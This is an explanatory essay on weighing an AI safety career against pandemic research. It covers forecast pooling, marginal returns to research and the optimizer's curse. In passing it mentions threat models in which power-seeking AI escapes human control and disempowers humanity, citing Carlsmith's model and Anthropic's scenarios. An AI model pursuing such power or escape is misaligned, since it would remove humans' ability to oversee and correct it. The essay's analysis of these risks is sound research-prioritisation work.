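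On questions that have resolved, the geometric mean has usually done slightly better than the arithmetic mean. *Aggregating forecasts* cites research by Satopää and colleagues in which the geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean at pooling about 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, with more weight on recent forecasts, the average squared error was 0.116 for the geometric mean of odds and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. But in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which pools repeated forecasts by AI systems, the geometric rule did not consistently outperform the arithmetic one.

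These tests are only modest evidence about AI catastrophe, because they cover questions that resolved soon enough to score and measure accuracy across many forecasts. The PhD is making one decision, in which the value of safety research is proportional to p, so mistaking 10% for 1% is a much more serious error than mistaking 1% for 0.1%.

### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

Alex Bates, a health economist who posts as Froolow, got both a low and a moderate probability of catastrophe from a single model. Bates's essay *"Dissolving" AI Risk* won a $25,000 third prize in a 2023 contest for challenges to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. Schukraft notes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

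Bates adapted a model by Joseph Carlsmith in which six conditions must all hold for AI to escape human control and cause a catastrophe. For example, safe AI systems must be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look useful, and AI systems that seek power must succeed in disempowering nearly all of humanity. Bates asked 42 people, mostly readers of online forums where AI risk is a common topic, how likely each condition was to hold if the earlier ones did. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each condition, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times.

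The geometric mean of odds across the 5,000 results was about 1.6%, and the arithmetic mean was 9.65%. Safety research would be worth 0.32 units to the PhD at the lower figure and 1.93 units at the higher one.

The two averages are far apart because multiplying probabilities produces many very low results. If four steps each have a 60% chance and a fifth has a 10% chance, the product is about 1.3%, even if the sixth step is certain. About half of Bates's results were below 3%, but about one in twenty were above 50%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that most people who worry about AI had overestimated it.

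One critic responded with an example involving coin flips. You first flip a fair coin. If it lands heads, your second flip uses a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. If it lands tails, your second flip uses one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance that the second flip lands heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of 99% and 1% is only 9.9%. The method also gives tails a 9.9% chance, so the two probabilities don't add up to 100%.

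Bates replied that the essay had used the geometric mean of odds. The geometric mean of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 is 1 to 1, or 50%, which is correct. The counterexample therefore applies to the geometric mean of probabilities but not to the geometric mean of odds. *Aggregating forecasts* points out that the two methods give the same result once the probabilities are scaled to add up to 100%.

The geometric mean of odds gets the right answer here only because 99% and 1% are equally far from 50%. If the second coin lands heads either 49% or 1% of the time, the chance of heads is 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. Someone who used 9% would turn down a bet that pays $80 on heads and costs $20 on tails, even though it earns $5 on average.

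Another critic found a contradiction in Bates's results. The essay gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone make the overall risk at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, so it can't be 1.6%. Bates's best defence was that the 5,000 results are more like forecasts by imaginary experts than like possible worlds, and that the geometric mean is a reasonable way to pool experts' forecasts. But then the results don't support the essay's main claim, which was about how likely we are to live in a low-risk world. Anyone who accepts that claim has to use the arithmetic mean, 9.65%.

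Bates cared more about the spread of results than about either average, and compared the situation to buying a house in an area where some houses have faulty wiring. The average house might have a 10% chance of catching fire each year, but yours has either a 1% chance or a 50% chance. You would do different things in each case, but only if you could find out which house you have. Until then, you have to use the average to decide how much insurance to buy.

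Randomly mixing different people's answers also caused a problem, because someone who is optimistic about one step may be optimistic about all of them, and mixing breaks that link. When Bates multiplied each person's own six answers instead, the geometric mean rose to 2.3% and the arithmetic mean to 17.3%. Mixing had therefore lowered both means by less than a factor of two, while the choice of mean changed the result by a factor of six or more.

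The critic with the two coins proposed pooling other people's estimates with the geometric mean of odds, then taking the arithmetic mean over your own remaining uncertainty. If the PhD pools the advisers' answers to 3.2% but thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, the PhD should act on 5.5% and choose safety research.

The second step is hard to reject for anyone who maximises expected value, but it is difficult to decide how much uncertainty should remain after the first. If the PhD still finds all four advisers' answers equally plausible, the arithmetic mean is 15.3% again and the geometric pooling has made no difference. Experts are also uncertain about their own answers, and a single best guess from each expert leaves that uncertainty out. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that this uncertainty accounted for about half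 of the total variation in the panel's forecasts, and disagreement between experts for the rest.

### Answers of zero

If a fifth adviser told the PhD that AI catastrophe was impossible, the arithmetic mean would fall from 15.3% to 12.2%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to zero, giving that adviser a veto over the other four. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists the lack of such a veto as a disadvantage of arithmetic pooling. But a veto is hard to justify for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because nobody has made an observation that rules it out. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's coin example, by contrast, someone can rule out a sequence of tosses because they saw one of the tosses come out differently.

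People who answer zero may simply mean that the chance is extremely small. Seven of the 163 tournament forecasts of extinction through AI were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. The analysis of the tournament data excludes the zeros from its averages, which makes the geometric mean usable but discards some of the most sceptical answers. Bates changed answers of 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%. This keeps the respondents in the sample, but 1% is much higher than many people who answer zero would accept.

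The geometric mean can depend strongly on the number that replaces a zero. If the PhD reads the fifth adviser's zero as one in a million, the pooled figure is 0.4%. If the PhD reads it as one in a billion, the figure is 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 12.2% in both cases. The median doesn't change either, because the fifth answer is the lowest in both cases. With five answers, the median is now 1%, so the PhD would choose pandemic research.

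A less arbitrary solution is to ask the fifth adviser for a number above zero. When that isn't possible, the PhD can try several replacements for the zero and see whether the decision changes. Bates similarly removed outlying answers, which raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%, above the PhD's break-even point.

### Shared evidence and how far to defer

Pooling experts' estimates is usually safer than picking one expert. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) compares pooling rules with an ideal forecaster who knows everything the experts know, assuming, roughly, that each additional expert adds less new information than the one before. With four experts, trusting one at random guarantees at least 25% of the ideal forecaster's improvement over the starting estimate, while taking the arithmetic mean guarantees about 41%.

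Without such an assumption, no rule can guarantee anything useful. Suppose two experts each see one of two coin tosses, and the question is whether the results differ. Each can only say 50%, although together they know the answer.

If the PhD also knows what the experts believed before they saw their evidence, moving the mean further from that starting point raises the guarantee to about 49%. Forecasters call this extremizing. Neyman and Roughgarden show that the adjustment should be large when the experts' information is independent and zero when they all know the same things.

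For the PhD, the advisers' starting point could matter more than anything else. Suppose all four started from the same probability π and then saw independent evidence. The correct pooled odds are

O = o₁ × o₂ × o₃ × o₄ × ((1 − π) / π)³.

The last factor corrects for the starting odds, which are already included in each adviser's answer but should count only once. If the advisers started from 10%, their four answers imply 0.08%. If they started from 1%, the same answers imply 52%, because the 10% and 50% would then reflect strong evidence for catastrophe. Real advisers rarely start from the same probability or have fully independent evidence, so the PhD shouldn't act on either figure. But extremizing without knowing the starting probability may push the estimate in the wrong direction.

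Advisers on AI risk probably share some evidence, since they read the same papers and talk to one another. Suppose the PhD learns that the two sceptical advisers formed their views together and decides to count them as one. The geometric mean of odds rises from 3.2% to 6.6%, and safety research becomes the better choice. If the PhD counts the two worried advisers as one instead, the geometric mean falls to 1.5%. The arithmetic mean favours safety research in both cases.

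The PhD can also give more weight to advisers who seem more reliable. The weights add up to 1, and each one multiplies a probability in the arithmetic mean or the logarithm of the odds in the geometric mean. If the other three advisers share the remaining weight equally, the adviser who said 50% needs a weight of about 3% for the arithmetic mean to reach break-even, compared with about 36% for the geometric mean of odds. A PhD who uses the arithmetic mean should therefore choose pandemic research only if they are almost certain that the most worried adviser is wrong.

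Deferring to an adviser means adopting some of their starting assumptions (their prior) as well as their evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that you may want only the evidence. Different starting assumptions helped sustain the disagreement between the sceptics and the worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. A PhD who already has a view on those assumptions would learn more by asking the advisers for their reasons than by averaging their numbers.

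## From the probability of catastrophe to the value of one more researcher

The PhD can't choose a job from a pooled probability alone. In the example, safety research was worth 20 × p units, with no explanation for the 20. That number stands for several judgements, some as uncertain as p, and changing any of them moves the break-even point.

### Four factors and a break-even point

The value of one more researcher is roughly the product of four factors:

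V = p × s × m × L.

Here p is the probability of AI catastrophe on the world's current course, s is the share of that probability that further safety research could remove, m is the fraction of that share that one more person removes, and L is the value a catastrophe would destroy. For instance, s = 0.5, m = 0.00001 and L = 4,000,000 units of good would give the PhD's figure of 20 × p, since s × m × L = 20.

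If the best alternative job does A units of good, safety research is better whenever

p > A / (s × m × L).

With A = 1 this gives the familiar 5%. If L were half as large, the break-even probability would rise to 10%. If research could remove only 2% of the risk instead of half, the break-even probability would be 1/0.8, or 125%, so even someone certain that catastrophe was coming should take the pandemic job.

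A less worried adviser can therefore give the PhD a stronger reason to join the field. If one adviser puts p at 50% and s at 10%, and another puts p at 10% and s at 80%, safety research is worth 2 units by the first adviser's figures and 3.2 by the second's.

A large L can make even a small p important. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to reduce the risk of extinction after AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. They find that the planner would pay a great deal even if catastrophe were unlikely, and conclude that the world spends far too little on safety research. This result supports a larger total budget if spending can reduce the risk, but it is much less informative about the value of one more researcher, which also depends on s and m.

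### How much the next researcher adds

In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to estimate progress on problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. His *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, published by the Global Priorities Project, assumes that a problem is solved all at once when total effort reaches its difficulty D, measured in a unit such as researcher-years. We don't know D, but we can name a low and a high figure that it probably lies between. Someone with no idea of the scale has no reason to think D more likely to fall between 1,000 and 2,000 researcher-years than between 2,000 and 4,000, so each doubling of effort within that range has the same chance of success.

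The chance of a solution by the time total effort reaches z is then

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x),

so the expected benefit grows with the logarithm of the resources. The slope of this curve, 1 / (z × ln(y/x)), is the chance that the next unit of effort brings the solution. It is proportional to 1/z, which means that when a field has already done twice as much work, the next researcher-year is worth half as much.

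People who have already spent z without success also know that D is larger than z. This raises the chance for the next unit to 1 / (z × ln(y/z)). If safety researchers had put in 10,000 researcher-years without success and thought the problem might take up to a million, the next year of work would have about a 1 in 46,000 chance of solving it. If they thought it might take up to 10 million, the chance would be about 1 in 69,000. Raising the upper limit tenfold lowers the chance by only a third in this example because the limit appears inside a logarithm.

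Cotton-Barratt argues that returns are often roughly logarithmic across a field of many problems too, because researchers take the easier problems first. For example, approvals of new drugs in the United States have risen linearly over time while the resources spent on them grew exponentially. One study of scientific contributors found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root relationship in new ones. AI safety is young, so its marginal returns may be falling more slowly than 1/z.

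Dividing a field's total impact by its headcount overstates what a newcomer adds. If returns are logarithmic from effort level x onward and the field is now at level z, the average impact is ln(z/x) times the marginal impact. The 1,000 researchers in the earlier example lowered the chance of catastrophe by an average of 0.001 percentage points each. If returns became logarithmic once the field had ten people, the next recruit would add only about 0.0002 points, because ln(1,000/10) is about 4.6. With square-root returns, the error would be smaller, because the average is exactly twice the marginal impact.

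A public calculation of a safety career's value from 2022 at first mistakenly used the average impact per researcher instead of the impact of adding one more. It divided a 10% chance that the whole field would avert a disaster by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that 500 people would surely have much more than half the chance of 1,000. If returns were logarithmic from ten people onwards, 500 people would have 85% of the chance of 1,000. The calculation's creator then added a correction for marginal impact.

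The logarithmic rule is a starting point for people who know little about a problem, and anything they do know can override it. One commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) noted that raising spending on COVID-19 vaccines from $1 million to $2 million had no real chance of getting a vaccine to billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion did. The post suggests that each doubling typically solves 10% of a problem, and argues that few worthwhile problems are more than ten times easier or harder than that. It makes an exception for problems that nobody knows how to attack. Another commenter pointed out that some people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, say the core of AI safety is such a problem. If they are right, another doubling of similar work may achieve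 almost nothing.

AI safety also differs from ordinary research in having a deadline. Cotton-Barratt estimates the value of fusion research by assuming that somebody will solve the problem eventually if it is solvable, so that an extra dollar mainly brings the solution forward. With $5 billion of annual spending, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time spending has grown a hundredfold, each dollar returns about

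0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × ln 100) = $22.

A method for controlling AI is worth nothing if it arrives after the catastrophe, whereas a fusion reactor that arrives ten years late is still worth having. The PhD's work therefore counts only if it adds to what the field achieves before the catastrophe. Someone who expects dangerous AI in five years should place little value on a project that will take ten.

### When a higher probability makes research less valuable

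In the formula V = 20 × p, safety research is worth more the more likely catastrophe is. This follows from the assumption that each researcher removes a fixed fraction of the risk, whatever its size. If each researcher instead removed a fixed number of percentage points, the value would be the same at every p, as long as there was that much risk left to remove.

A third possibility is that research shifts the odds of catastrophe by a fixed proportion. Suppose a large research programme halves the odds. A 50% risk falls to 33%, a drop of 17 points. A 1% risk falls to about 0.5%, and a 99% risk to about 98%. These drops are much smaller because the outcome is already nearly certain.

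For small changes, calculus gives the exact relationship. The log-odds of catastrophe are ℓ = ln(p / (1 − p)). Solving for p and differentiating gives

dp/dℓ = p(1 − p).

If one more researcher lowers ℓ by a fixed small amount, p falls by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). The table compares the two versions of the PhD's formula.

| Credence in catastrophe | p(1 − p) | Value if research removes a fixed fraction (20 × p) | Value if research shifts the log-odds (20 × p(1 − p)) |
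|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.02 units | 0.02 units |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.2 units | 0.2 units |
| 10% | 0.09 | 2 units | 1.8 units |
| 50% | 0.25 | 10 units | 5 units |
| 99% | 0.01 | 19.8 units | 0.2 units |

The two versions barely differ when p is below 10%, so most sceptics can ignore the distinction, but it matters for people who are very worried. In the log-odds version, safety research beats pandemic research only when p is between about 5.3% and 94.7%. Someone who shared Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.9% would put the same low value on another researcher as someone whose estimate was 0.1%.

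But the upper break-even point depends on pandemic research being worth 1 unit whether or not an AI catastrophe follows. If the catastrophe kills the people whom better vaccines would have saved, much of that unit is lost. If all of it is lost, pandemic research is worth only 1 − p units. Safety research is worth 20 × p(1 − p), so the factor 1 − p cancels and safety research is better at every probability above 5%. For a very pessimistic PhD, the choice therefore also depends on how soon each job would do its good, since preventing an outbreak next year has value even if catastrophe comes in 20 years.

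Research may not act on the log-odds. Howes (2020), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, notes that statisticians use the scale mainly because it is mathematically convenient, which doesn't make it realistic. It is useful here mainly because it captures a plausible pattern, in which effort changes the probability of an outcome least when that outcome is almost certain or almost impossible. A breakthrough could be an exception and cut the risk from 99% to 10%, though someone who estimates the risk at 99% presumably considers such a breakthrough very unlikely.

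### Which uncertainty research can change

Two people who both put the probability of catastrophe at 50% can still have good reason to disagree about the value of research. Suppose someone draws one ball from an urn of 100, and a black ball means catastrophe. One urn contains 50 black balls. A second contains either 1 or 99, and a coin toss has already decided which. The chance of drawing black is 50% for both urns.

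Suppose that before the draw a researcher can lower the log-odds of black by a small amount, whatever the urn contains. This lowers the probability of black, p, by about p(1 − p) times that amount. For the first urn, p(1 − p) is 0.25. For the second it is 0.0099, whichever way the coin landed, so the same work reduces the risk by about 1/25 as much. Nearly all the uncertainty about the second urn is about what it already contains, whereas the uncertainty about the first is about the draw, which the researcher can influence.

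In general, if someone is unsure which of several values p has, and P is their average, then

average of p(1 − p) = P(1 − P) − variance of p.

Disagreement about what kind of world we live in therefore makes research worth less than the headline probability suggests. If the PhD thinks each of the four advisers is equally likely to be right, P is 15.3%, and putting that number into the log-odds formula makes safety research worth 2.6 units. Calculating the value separately for each adviser and then averaging gives about 1.8 units, which is still more than pandemic research is worth, but by a much smaller margin.

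Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes the company's uncertainty in similar terms. In its optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely enough to prevent catastrophe. In its pessimistic ones, controlling AI much more capable than people is essentially impossible. Anthropic expects safety research to matter most in the scenarios between these, where catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort could prevent it. The company builds such systems and benefits if people believe research like its own can succeed, but the reasoning doesn't depend on how likely each scenario is. The PhD could ask an adviser who says 50% how much of that comes from the middle scenarios.

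In a comment on the Global Priorities Project's post, Cotton-Barratt gave a rule for handling the chance that a problem has no solution, which is to estimate the value of the work assuming a solution exists, then multiply by the probability that one does. Someone who thinks AI safety has a 30% chance of being solvable should value research on a solution at 30% of what they would if they were certain it was solvable.

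The value of research that reveals which urn we have must be calculated differently. If people could learn that they had the urn with 99 black balls and decline to draw, the overall risk would fall from 50% to 0.5%. Anthropic says that in a pessimistic scenario its job would be to gather evidence of the danger and help persuade the world to stop. Testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour can therefore be valuable even to someone who has little hope of fixing that behaviour. This value depends on developers and governments stopping in response to the evidence, which may be why many safety leaders in the 2026 survey ranked advocacy and policy above technical work.

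### How much future is left to save

The value at stake, L, may also depend on how dangerous the world is. If humanity keeps facing other serious risks, preventing one catastrophe may only delay extinction. In an example from Howes, permanently halving the annual risk of extinction from 50% to 25% adds two years to humanity's expected survival, while halving it from 1% to 0.5% adds 100 years.

The philosopher David Thorstad develops the point in *High risk, low reward*. In the simplest version of the argument, each century of human existence has value v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

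v(1 − r) / r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Suppose people reduce the risk in this century alone by a fraction f. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v for this century plus the expected value of all later ones, which together come to v/r. The benefit is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v.

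The value of cutting the risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how large the risk is. Cutting it from 20% to 10% is worth exactly as much as cutting it from 2% to 1%, and eliminating this century's risk is worth one century of human existence. If people can instead remove a fixed number of percentage points, the benefit is larger when the risk is small, because there is more future to save.

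Thorstad also considers a future that improves over time. If the value of each century grows linearly, so that the hundredth is worth 100 times as much as the first, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 50v when r is 0.2% but only 0.5v when r is 20%. Growth raises the value of safety work, but it also makes that value fall more steeply as the estimated risk rises. If centuries did not improve and the starting risk were 20%, even cutting the risk by 10% in every century would be worth only five ninths of a century.

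The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. Thorstad includes this in the model by letting the high risk r last for N centuries before it drops. Almost all the value of reducing risk now is then proportional to

r(1 − r)^(N − 1),

multiplied by the value of the safe future. If the danger ends after this century, research is worth more when the risk is higher, as the PhD's original formula assumed. If it lasts two centuries, the expression becomes r(1 − r), the same curve as in the log-odds model but for a different reason: here 1 − r is the chance of surviving the second century. The table shows what a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth, in centuries of human existence, if r is 20%.

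| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares the extremes to two people, one with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend and the other with the same chance on each day of a year. The first should spend a lot on staying alive, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and should try to enjoy the time left.

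Thorstad doubts that the period of danger will be short. Writers who expect humanity to grow wiser rarely explain how this would reduce the risk at least a hundredfold, as their argument requires. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts that richer societies will spend enough on safety to push the risk towards zero. But he treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas most pessimists blame new technology, and he assumes that societies divide their resources optimally.

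The paper deliberately leaves aside the argument that matters most here, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by helping humanity manage every other risk. Someone who finds this likely can treat AI catastrophe as a one-time risk, with a long future to follow if humanity avoids it. They would still need a reason to think that controllable AI would also prevent wars and engineered pandemics, which it might make worse.

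The possibility of a safe future can dominate the calculation even if the PhD thinks it unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.1% per century, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% forever. The expected benefit of the 10% cut is 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 1.7 centuries, which is 17 times the benefit if the risk were sure to stay high. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who similarly argues that, given how little we know, it would be overconfident to be nearly certain either that humanity will survive for a billion years or that it won't.

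So Thorstad's argument greatly reduces L for someone who is sure that high risk will continue, but much less for someone who is unsure. It hardly affects a PhD who counts only people alive today. It also doesn't favour pandemic research aimed at preventing extinction, because the value of that research depends on the same future. But it strengthens the case for work that brings benefits soon, such as faster detection of ordinary outbreaks.

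### Two published calculations

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, an April 2026 calculation by a university student, puts numbers on all of these factors. It sets p at 0.75% and assumes that each doubling of the field's total effort removes 5% of the risk. A new graduate with 3.6 working years before AGI arrives would add about 1.7 years of average-quality research to the field's total of roughly 15,000 years. The calculation counts only 30% of this contribution, because someone else might have done the job equally well. It assumes a catastrophe would mean the loss of about 90 billion lives, most of them future ones. The student concludes that the career does as much good as giving $13.6 million to GiveWell's charities today. Matching it would take about $5.1 million a year, since donations lose some of their value if AI soon ends poverty or kills the people they saved.

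The arithmetic can be reproduced only roughly. With logarithmic returns, the student's inputs imply that the graduate removes about 8 millionths of the risk. Multiplying that by 0.75%, 30% and 90 billion gives about 1,650 lives, or $6.6 million at the student's $4,000 per life, which is around half the published total. The post also reports that lowering the 5% to 3% would cut the annual figure to $1 million, whereas simple multiplication would give about $3 million.

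These discrepancies are small next to the error in p. With everything else unchanged, replacing the mistaken 0.75% with the forecasters' actual 25% raises the equivalent donation from $5.1 million to about $170 million a year. If research shifts the log-odds instead, the donation rises to about $130 million.

The student argues that rejecting safety work requires several sceptical beliefs at once, which seems overconfident. But moderate changes to the estimates multiply too. Suppose that each doubling of effort removes 0.5% of the risk, that 3% of the graduate's work is a real addition, and that 9 billion lives are at stake, not much more than today's population. Each figure is a tenth of the student's. Together they reduce the result from $5.1 million a year to $5,100, which many graduates could donate. Correcting p to 25% would raise it to $170,000, more than most graduates could donate.

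Of these inputs, the 30% has especially weak support. The student describes it as a judgement call, and cites as evidence that applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, were growing by 80% a year while the number of working researchers grew by 25%. The student takes this to mean that good people don't automatically fill every role. It could equally mean that far more people want these jobs than can get them, which would make a typical applicant easier to replace.

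The figure of 90 billion lives rests on an assumption much like Thorstad's. The student assumes that humanity faces a 2% risk of extinction from other causes in every generation, and that half of AI catastrophes would be permanent. Raising the 2% to 20% would leave about 16 billion lives at stake. The 2022 calculation that first divided by headcount was more optimistic because it included many more future people. It also used the average researcher's output for a newcomer, on the grounds that a few people probably do most of the valuable work and newcomers can't know in advance whether they will be among them. In the student's figures, a beginner's output is well below average.

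In both calculations, safety research comes out as extremely valuable under a wide range of assumptions. Their agreement is weak evidence because they share too many assumptions. The student took the idea of a fixed reduction per doubling from the comments on the earlier calculation. The estimates are also noisy enough to need correcting before the PhD compares them with better-measured alternatives. Neither calculation subtracts anything for the chance that the research makes matters worse.

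### Research that does harm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, told the student in a comment on the April 2026 post that it is easy to have a large effect but hard to have a good one. On this view, even useless research does harm because it distracts people, and overstated results encourage false confidence. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* cites the example of Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI millions of dollars early on and so may have helped build a company that increased the danger.

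The simplest way to include this is to let m be an average of good and bad results:

m = q × g − (1 − q) × b,

where q is the chance that the work helps, g is how much it helps if it does, and b is how much damage it does otherwise. Suppose the PhD's 20 assumed that research always helps, and that harm would be as large as the benefit. With a 90% chance of helping, the 20 becomes 16 and break-even rises from 5% to 6.25%. With a 70% chance it becomes 8, and break-even is 12.5%, so an adviser who says 10% would now favour pandemic research. With a 50% chance, the value is zero whatever p is.

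When Michael Dickens, another commenter, pointed out the missing term, the student suggested something close to the 90% case. The 70% figure is a default setting in a 2023 cost-effectiveness model from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. According to a third commenter, the model assumes that a small project on AI misalignment has a 96.4% chance of no effect and that, if it has an effect, there is a 70% chance the effect is good. When the model allows for a very long future, its average across 150,000 simulations can be positive on one run and negative on the next. The average stabilises only after billions of simulations, because a few extreme results dominate it.

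Rethink Priorities also warns that its model draws each input independently. If safety projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads fastest through space, they would do harm where the most is at stake, and their expected value could become hugely negative.

Safety research may do some harm that doesn't shrink as p does. Suppose it makes AI products easier to sell, and the resulting speed-up does 0.5 units of harm however likely catastrophe was. The PhD's formula becomes 20 × p − 0.5. The value of p at which safety research matches pandemic research rises to 7.5%, and below 2.5% safety research is worse than doing nothing. A sceptic about AI risk therefore has more reason than a worried person to avoid safety work with commercial side effects.

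This term varies greatly between projects. Dickens advised against starting a safety career without a theory of how past work did harm and a plan for avoiding similar harm. He thought building such a theory mattered more than adjusting a model's inputs. The PhD could apply this by comparing projects within the field. A method that makes chatbots more useful to customers may speed up AI development, while theoretical work with no commercial use probably won't. Someone who can't say whether a project is more likely to help or harm can't justify a value for q or get one from the formula.

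## Why the option that looks best is usually overrated

An estimate of what one more safety researcher achieves multiplies several uncertain factors, so it could easily be far too high or far too low. Even if both errors are equally likely at first, the estimate for the job the PhD picks is more likely to be too high than too low, because the PhD picks the job with the highest estimate and an overestimated job is more likely to come first.

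### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within 1 of the true value. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks the option with the highest estimate overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

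The overestimate shrinks when the options' true values are further apart, because small errors are then less likely to change their order. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper reports that when the true values are one unit apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are three units apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in its simulation.

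Adding options has the opposite effect. If N equally good options have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the winner's average overestimate is

σ × m_N,

where m_N is the average of the highest of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. Doubling the typical error doubles the overestimate, while going from ten options to 100 raises it by about 60%.

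Auctions have a similar problem called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has often overestimated what the prize is worth. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a classroom experiment in which students bid for a jar worth $8.00 and the average winning bid was $10.01. In other experiments, groups of three or four bidders made some profit, but groups of six or seven lost money.

The statistician Andrew Gelman notes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse need not lead to bad decisions. In Smith and Winkler's example, the analyst loses nothing by picking the option with the highest estimate, and is wrong only about how good it is. The choice itself can be wrong when some estimates are much less reliable than others, because an unreliable estimate is more likely to have an error large enough to put its option on top.

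### Correcting an estimate with a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution for how good options of this kind usually are. If the prior and the errors are both normal,

corrected value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean,

α = 1 / (1 + (σ_V / σ_μ)²).

Here σ_V is the standard deviation of the estimate's error and σ_μ is the standard deviation of the true values. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage because it moves every estimate towards the prior mean, and it moves unreliable estimates furthest.

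Suppose that options have an average value of 1 with a standard deviation of 1. A speculative option has an estimate of 10 with an error of 3. Its α is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so its corrected value is

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

A better-measured option has an estimate of 3 with an error of 0.5. Its α is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, which gives

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6.

The speculative option looked more than three times as good, but after correction the other option is the better choice. If the prior and the error sizes are right, the corrected estimate for whichever option has the highest corrected value is also right on average, no matter how many options were compared.

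That condition is hard to meet because the answer can depend heavily on the prior. The table shows the same two estimates corrected with four priors, all centred on 1.

| Prior | Estimate 10, error 3 | Estimate 3, error 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Normal, standard deviation 3 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Heavy-tailed (Cauchy, scale 1) | 6.5 | 2.8 |

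In the last row, half of all options are worth between 0 and 2, but extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. An option estimated at 10 is therefore quite likely to be a real outlier, so its estimate shrinks much less. People who think a few careers do hundreds of times as much good as the typical one hold something like this prior.

Using a normal prior when the true effects are heavy-tailed can do more harm than good. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) warns that Bayesian corrections may be especially sensitive to the prior when applied to selected winners. In simulations in the 2026 version of the paper, standard shrinkage with a normal prior did worse than taking estimates at face value when the true effects had extremely heavy tails.

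Very high estimates are nearly useless if the errors have heavier tails than the true values. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper about training AI systems on imperfect measures of success, proves that under this condition, as a threshold rises, the expected value of an option whose estimate exceeds it approaches that of the average option. Multiplying several guesses can easily produce such errors, so a spectacular result may be a reason to look for a mistake.

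### Simulated charities and portfolios

The blogger titotal tested the curse by simulating an evaluator who ranks 30 charities by their estimated lives saved per million dollars. The charities' true effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives. When the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 50 lives, the evaluator typically overestimates the top-ranked charity by about 50 lives, but still picks the best one slightly more than half the time.

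In another simulation, titotal made half the charities speculative, with estimation errors four times as large but true effects no better on average. The evaluator then picked a speculative charity 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives. Shrinkage, which multiplied the estimates for well-studied charities by 0.8 and those for speculative ones by 0.2, did better still, with the evaluator choosing correctly about 75% of the time.

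Splitting the money among the top few charities mostly didn't help in the simulations. It reduced the overestimate, because the runners-up had benefited less from lucky errors, but it also saved fewer lives, because the top charity still saved the most on average. This was true when all the errors were equally large and when they varied smoothly from one charity to the next. A small portfolio helped when one charity's estimate was, unknown to the funder, ten times as uncertain as the others, because that charity often ranked first without deserving to. The simulations leave out diminishing returns, which give funders a separate reason to spread their money.

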